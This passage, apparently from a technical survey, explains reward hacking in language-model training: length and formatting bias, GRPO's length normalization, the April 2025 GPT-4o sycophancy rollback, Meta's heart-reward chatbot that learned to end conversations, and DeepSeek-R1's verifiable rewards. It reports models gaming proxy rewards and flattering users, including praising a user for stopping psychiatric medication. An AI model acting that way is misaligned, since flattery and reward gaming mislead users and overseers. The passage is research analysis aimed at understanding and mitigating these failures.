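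However, light tails alone can't guarantee that gold scores won't fall. They fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so if those proxies also had light tails, another assumption must have failed. It was most likely the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality, because a proxy tends to make its worst mistakes on strange texts, which are often bad.

### Ensembles, bounded rewards and fresh comparisons

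An ensemble scores each text with several reward models, and taking the lowest score helps when the models disagree. Suppose three models give a good text 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and a strange one 5.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are almost equal, at 1.97 and 1.93, but the minimums are 1.8 and 0.3.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. For k models whose errors have variance v and correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). If half of one model's proxy gain is real, averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83%, but with a correlation of 0.8 it rises only to 54%. High correlations are a concern because Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensemble members with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. In one of the cited papers, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do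 not eliminate reward hacking".

A trainer can also limit the reward by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the result through the logistic function, which gives the predicted chance that people prefer the new text to the reference. High scores then hardly differ, so 3 and 10 above the reference become 0.95 and 0.99995. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but the policy learns little from real differences among very good texts. Bounding doesn't change which text best-of-n picks, because the order of the scores stays the same.

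For best-of-n, the equivalent is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-n draws one of the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives bounds on the true reward this achieves. Always taking the top sample is better when the proxy is accurate, but an intermediate degree of greediness is best when it has errors.

Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons addresses the problem of unfamiliar texts most directly. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a trainer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy each time, and α and β stay the same, the gold score becomes

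k·(d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)) = d·(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

The last term is the gain. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, with diminishing returns. The estimate fails for very many rounds because the formula breaks down when each round is too short. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so by this account it doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

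Wang and colleagues tested spot checks during training. A random share of the policy's texts received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated them by too much. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of texts instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about four points, while rare checks with heavy penalties were hardly better than no checks. Each run used about 307,000 texts, so checking 20% means about 61,000 gold scores. If people had to provide these, it would take about as much labeling as the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their whole project.

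## Preference rewards and the length of answers

Training on a preference reward usually makes a model's answers longer, as it did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from such training comes from length alone.

They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three public datasets, each with a different source of preferences:

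| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Comparisons | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human labellers | 19,600 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Votes on Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | A language model prompted to write a better and a worse answer | 40,000 | 59 | 94 |

### Comparing answers of similar length

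The reward rose on all three datasets. To separate the part of the increase due to length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands, compared the average reward before and after training within each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

Suppose a model writes short answers 80% of the time, which score 0, and long answers 20% of the time, which score 1. Its average score is 0.2. After training, short answers score 0.1, long answers score 1.1, and 80% of its answers are long. The average is now 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Only 0.1 of that gain comes from higher scores at each length, and the other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often.

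Reward gains within length bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with three times the KL weight, which kept the lengths before and after training closer together. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack answers were already near the length limit, so there was less room to increase the reward by making them longer.

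### Training on length alone

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

r(y) = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the answer's length in tokens and L is the target length, which is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They kept the KL penalty. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

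| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model in this test. The first version of the paper also reports direct comparisons between the two, in which the length reward won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack, so the reward model was somewhat better on technical questions.

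The simulated annotators may favor long answers, but that can't explain the WebGPT result. The longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost to the starting model slightly more often than it won, while the length-trained policy won with answers averaging 118 tokens, so training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive text. The result may also come from the peakiness effect that Choshen and colleagues described in translation, in which words that were already likely become more likely whatever the reward. A run with a constant reward would help to separate the two explanations.

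### How a slight preference becomes a large effect

The longer answer was preferred in a modest majority of comparisons: 55.7% for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had average correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

Part of the increase in answer length originates in the training of the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from those pairs. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that matched the label. Length is easy to learn, and the model relied on it when it learned little else from the data. On WebGPT, the model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, only about six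 points better than always choosing the longer answer.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.23. With the KL weight of 0.04 used here, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

A simple model gives the effect on average length. Suppose the reference model's lengths follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and each token adds a to the reward. The ideal policy's lengths then follow

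π⋆(n) ∝ exp( −(n − μ)²/(2σ²) + a·n/β )

which is a bell curve with the same variance and a mean of μ + a·σ²/β. Take a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, and suppose that 50 extra tokens raise the chance of winning from 50% to 55.7%. Then a is about 0.0046, and the average length doubles to about 203.

The variance in this formula may also explain why training changes length more than quality. A policy regularly samples both longer and shorter answers, so the update has plenty of variation in length. The policy may sample answers with a clearly better explanation much less often.

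### When a longer answer is better

People sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it can contain more information. The first version of the paper doesn't treat this preference as an error. It measures how much the reward improves apart from length, and presents the very small improvement on two datasets as the concern.

The sample answers support both views. One user asked which mixture a magnet can separate. The starting model answered paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model gave the correct answer, iron nails and aluminium nails, with a long explanation. Another user asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on the phone system Symbian. The starting model gave little more than links. The trained model gave a detailed answer, but it referred to Android.

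The effect also depends on what the reward is for. A reward model trained on harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it didn't lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. All the main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and public data, so the problem may be smaller for companies with better preference data.

### Changing PPO or the preference data

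On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. The shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, so the extra hundred tokens had apparently added almost nothing. Leaving overlong answers out of the updates gave 127 tokens and a 48% win rate, and tripling the KL weight gave 120 tokens and 45%. Changes to PPO did worse on the other datasets, with win rates of 41% to 46%. An explicit length penalty worked only on RLCD. In the other two settings, the reward did not rise during training. No change to PPO brought answers back to their length before PPO training.

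Changing the preference data had more varied results. Balancing removes comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. Augmentation adds comparisons in which an answer to the question beats an answer to a different question. Each cell shows the reward model's accuracy and the correlation between its rewards and answer length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
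|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance and hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. The study's clearest success, however, came from balancing on Stack, where the policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. Its reward model was eight points less accurate on held-out comparisons than the original, which had gained some of its accuracy by favoring length. Held-out accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which reward would train the better policy. Augmentation won 58% of the time on Stack without shortening the answers, but only 44% on RLCD.

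### ODIN: a separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. The Bradley–Terry loss uses their sum, so together they have to account for the human choices. A second loss,

|corr(r_Q, n)| − corr(r_L, n)

is lowest when the quality output has no correlation with length n and the length output has a perfect one. A third loss discourages overlap between the weights of the two outputs. Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q alone.

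On conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, a rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The accuracy figures look less good when split by which answer people preferred:

| Reward model | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still chose wrongly more than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, so roughly half of the excess over people's rate remained. This may be because the second loss measures correlation among the preferred answers in a batch and, separately, among the rejected ones, so it never compares the two answers to the same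 prompt.

ODIN produced better policies when Chen and colleagues trained many with different settings and compared them at equal average length. At 210 tokens and above, GPT-4 rated the best ODIN policies higher than the best ordinary ones, including those trained with a length penalty of the form r − α·n. The penalty also improved policies, but less than ODIN did. Eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts preferred ODIN's policies at each of three lengths.

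Removing the effect of length from a reward can also remove a legitimate preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later tests in which both balanced data and separate outputs lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that reward models rely on several related surface features, so suppressing one shifts the optimization pressure to the others.

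### Length-controlled evaluation

A biased judge can hide the problem by approving of the extra length. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 models as both judge and baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected its win rates with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ·tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

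The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting the middle term to zero gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Several open models trained on preferences did worse after the correction, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias.

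The correction created a new loophole. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters made its poor results look like an effect of length, so the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. The method also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, so a model gets no credit for writing a longer answer when a question needs one.

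### Length bias in the update rule

Answers can also get longer when the reward doesn't favour length. The original version of GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, divides the total loss over each answer's tokens by the answer's length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that, among wrong answers, this favours longer ones.

Suppose a policy gives two wrong answers to the same question, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Both have a reward of 0 and, in a group of four with one correct answer, an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. If both answers begin with the same steps, and then the short one states its result while the long one continues with "Wait", the update discourages stating the result ten times as strongly as it discourages "Wait". The policy therefore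 becomes more likely to continue. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones instead.

The remedy is to divide by the same constant for every answer instead of by the answer's length. In the example, dividing by 1,000 gives every token of both answers −0.00058. A perfect scorer wouldn't help, because both answers already have the right score. The original policy gradient doesn't divide by answer length. Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly.

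Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with similar accuracy. Some of the growth may come from GRPO's division by answer length, although developers often take growing length as a sign that a model is learning to reflect on its work.

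*RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise reports that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs grow longer without becoming more accurate. But the bias doesn't explain every difference between training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a comparison of the two with the corrected rule and found the same performance trends.

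All five open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues checked also divided by answer length. One was Hugging Face's TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used, so the update rule may have contributed to the longer answers they observed. But the reward model was probably the stronger influence, because the balanced Stack reward made answers shorter and the harmlessness reward left their length unchanged.

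### Bold text, lists and exclamation marks

Formatting can raise a score, as length can. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined seven surface patterns in preference data and found that people and GPT-4 favored longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Such features are easy to count, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text.

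*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can ignore style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrites each correct and incorrect answer in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. In the hard cases, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on these cases. Progress since then looks modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that two versions of a reward model designed to resist style cues reached 60.4% and 59.2% on the hard cases, gains of 2.7 and 2.0 points.

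Reward models only partly share people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers in one respect at a time and compared the reward models' choices with people's. The choices differed by only about 15% for structured formatting, such as lists, so much of the models' preference for lists may come from people. They differed by more than 50% for vague wording and needless jargon, and the preference for jargon seems to come largely from the models. The gap for length was also substantial.

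Benchmarks can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a set of human preference tests, for features that predict which answer is preferred. In its Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest signs of a rejected answer involved length and formatting rather than particular words. A reward model could score well on this subset by penalizing long, heavily formatted answers without judging their content.

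Correcting a reward model for length sometimes makes its length bias worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models whose developers had already tried to remove this bias, and in one of them the rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models and found severe failures on some kinds of reward hacking. It then edited the final scoring layer without retraining, using a small set of good answers paired with superficially polished ones. The paper reports that the bias involves several directions in the network's internal activations, not just one for length.

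The direction of the length bias can also vary by subject. On mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers, even among answers labeled as preferred. A fixed length penalty would make that bias worse.

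## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Agreeing with the user, like writing at length, can raise an answer's score without making it better. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when the facts or good judgment call for something else. A sycophantic model might praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer because the user doubts it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had trained this version with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes.

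### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the end of April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, has most of the detail.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

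The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

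The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI lists thumbs votes among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update's training had also used them as a reward. The film-review tutorial had a similar problem, because it used the same classifier for both the reward and the evaluation.

OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests found, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. It "believes" that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of OpenAI's statements about the update includes the reward weights, sycophancy scores for the two versions, or results from a training run without the thumbs reward, which would be the most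 direct test of the explanation.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and to give more weight to hands-on testers. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users. In the April statement, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs votes.

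### Adding rewards together

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. It hasn't said how it combines them. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

r(y) = w_1·r_1(y) + w_2·r_2(y) + … + w_k·r_k(y)

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. In this invented example, the primary reward has weight 1 and the approval reward has weight w.

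| Answer | Primary reward | Approval reward | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once w exceeds 0.25, although the primary reward is still higher for the candid one. A weight this low is enough because the two answers' approval scores are four times as far apart as their primary scores.

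Flattery can become more common even before the order reverses. With a KL weight of 0.05 and no approval reward, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the candid answer over the flattering one by e^(0.10/0.05), or 7.4. The factor falls to 1.5 at w = 0.2 and 0.67 at w = 0.3. This is one way a new reward could weaken the influence of an old one.

The example also shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail when combined. Suppose another change, such as new training data, narrows the candid answer's lead on the primary reward from 0.10 to 0.05. The candid answer still wins if that is the only change, or if the only change is an approval reward with w = 0.2. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.03.

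### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour agreeable answers had some experimental support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

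The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

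Another experiment used 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty, to test the preference model used to train Claude 2. The model scored answers that agreed with each misconception and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

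The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because the agreeing answers were also more detailed and polished. Each was the best of 4,096 samples according to another preference model, while the bare corrections gave no details. Sharma and colleagues chose this design to imitate a capable but sycophantic model.

Crowd-workers without internet access also chose between a response that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

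During reinforcement learning with its preference model, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and adjusted its feedback to their preferences. But when researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, repeated mistakes became less common.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when training makes sycophancy worse. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and M_correct the average over the answers that correct the claim. The formula for the ideal policy then gives a new share of

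p' = p·M_agree / (p·M_agree + (1 − p)·M_correct)

This is higher than p exactly when M_agree is higher than M_correct. When β is large, the result depends almost entirely on which group has the higher average reward. When β is small, a few very high scores can decide it.

For example, suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 3. Corrections have by far the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If half of the reference model's answers agree with the claim, training has these effects:

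| β | M_agree | M_correct | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 50% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

Light training reduces sycophancy here, and stronger training increases it. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would get a misleadingly good result.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken view. For each prompt containing such a view, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from more samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

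They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false claim. When λ = β·log(M_agree/M_correct) is positive, the trainer subtracts it from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example with β = 0.5, λ is 0.86, and the share of agreeing answers returns to 50%. The trainer needs to know which claims are false and needs a program that recognizes agreement, whose mistakes the policy may learn to exploit. The researchers haven't trained a model with this exact penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

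### How a thumbs vote differs from a paid comparison

A paid labeller follows instructions to compare two or more assigned answers, while a user chooses whether to vote and has usually seen only one. A user who has read only a flattering review of their business plan may not know that another answer would have pointed out a flaw in it.

Voluntary voting can also distort the result. Suppose 2% of users give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and 0.5% give it a thumbs-down, while a candid answer gets a thumbs-up from 1.5% and a thumbs-down from another 1.5%. The flattering answer has 80% positive votes and the candid one 50%, even though at least 97% of users did not vote in each case.

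Users also vote on answers to their own questions, so they may hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. The crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were judging answers to someone else's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on votes from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent judgments, but they haven't tested this.

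*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate, because many of the users' claims were true. For false or unsound claims about moral and personal matters, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in other ways, and all three contain comparisons instead of votes on single answers.

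### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published how much weight it gave an approval reward and a comparison with a model trained without that reward, while OpenAI published neither. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers trained a classifier on a million answers to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights set the balance between separate training tasks rather than combining several scores for one answer.

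| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million answers.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Answer length hardly changed, because the researchers had made sure the classifier's scores depended little on length.

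Han and colleagues describe the new tone as more positive and "bubbly", but they didn't measure whether the models agreed with false claims more often. The classifier was some cause for concern because it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. As a remedy, they suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In the business-plan example, a minimum primary score of 0.65 would rule out the flattering answer however much users liked it.

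They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Thumbs-up votes were also linked to continued use, but more weakly. These correlations don't show that training a model to earn more hearts keeps people using it, since satisfied users may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

### Sycophancy without user votes

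Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed open models through training and found that sycophancy was largely in place after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. On most benchmarks, preference training often had little or no further effect. For all three models studied, the four datasets with the strongest signs of sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning.

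Evidence is mixed on whether models are sycophantic after pre-training alone. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early study found sycophancy in such models, but a later check did not find it in OpenAI's models.

The increase in flattery from one version of GPT-4o to the next probably came from post-training rather than pre-training, since OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of post-training. But post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had changed several things at once. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is therefore a plausible cause, though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

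A reward can favour agreement even when no person votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scores from a language-model judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, as likely to encourage sycophancy. When the judge's instructions emphasized these values, the trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasized the opposite.

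They also tested 14 finished models, including several from 2026, on 3,298 prompts written to invite inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the prompt raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini and 7.0 on average. A profile of a different person had little effect. The users were invented, so the size of the effect may differ in real conversations. Still, the result suggests that memory can increase sycophancy more generally than OpenAI had evidence for in 2025.

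## Checked answers and unit tests as rewards

For some tasks, a program can decide whether an answer is right, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run the model's code against unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and check what it returns. This kind of reward is called verifiable. *SmolTulu* (2024) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed zero-or-one score based on the true outcome. A program can also check whether a response keeps to a word limit, but checking it against a known answer makes the reward depend on whether the content is correct.

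### DeepSeek-R1: a reward for the final answer

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO. Its first experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a 671-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as an assistant, and it used no example solutions. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, because they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that lead to an answer.

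The reward has two parts with equal weight:

r(y) = r_accuracy(y) + r_format(y)

For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, where a program can find it. A typical checker takes the last box, strips out spaces and units, and compares the rest with the reference answer, either character by character or as a mathematical expression. For programming problems, the checker compiles the model's code and runs it on a set of test cases. The model also gets a format reward for writing its reasoning between two tags. Neither the correctness reward nor the format reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

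Suppose the accuracy and format rewards are each 0 or 1. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the ones with the right tags still score higher, so the model can learn the format before it solves anything. Once every answer has the tags, only accuracy affects the advantages.

DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning, because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing time and complicated the process. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers, about 5.3 million in all, compared with a million summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' runs. The KL weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't tie the policy to the original model. Going by Gao and colleagues' curves, that much optimization against a learned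 reward model might well have pushed the true reward past its peak.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model discovered for itself, but Liu and colleagues' work on GRPO gives reason not to treat length alone as a sign of better reasoning.

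R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward did not penalize. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers started again from the original model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They also added the share of words in the target language to the reward, which made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse.

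| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with checks only | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
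| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning added 15 points on AIME and about 6 on AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality. The last stage added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. That stage introduced reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used their scores only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

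### Problems that the model sometimes solves

If k of the G answers in a group are right, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The advantages are therefore

right answer: √((G − k)/k)

wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

For DeepSeek's groups of 16, this gives:

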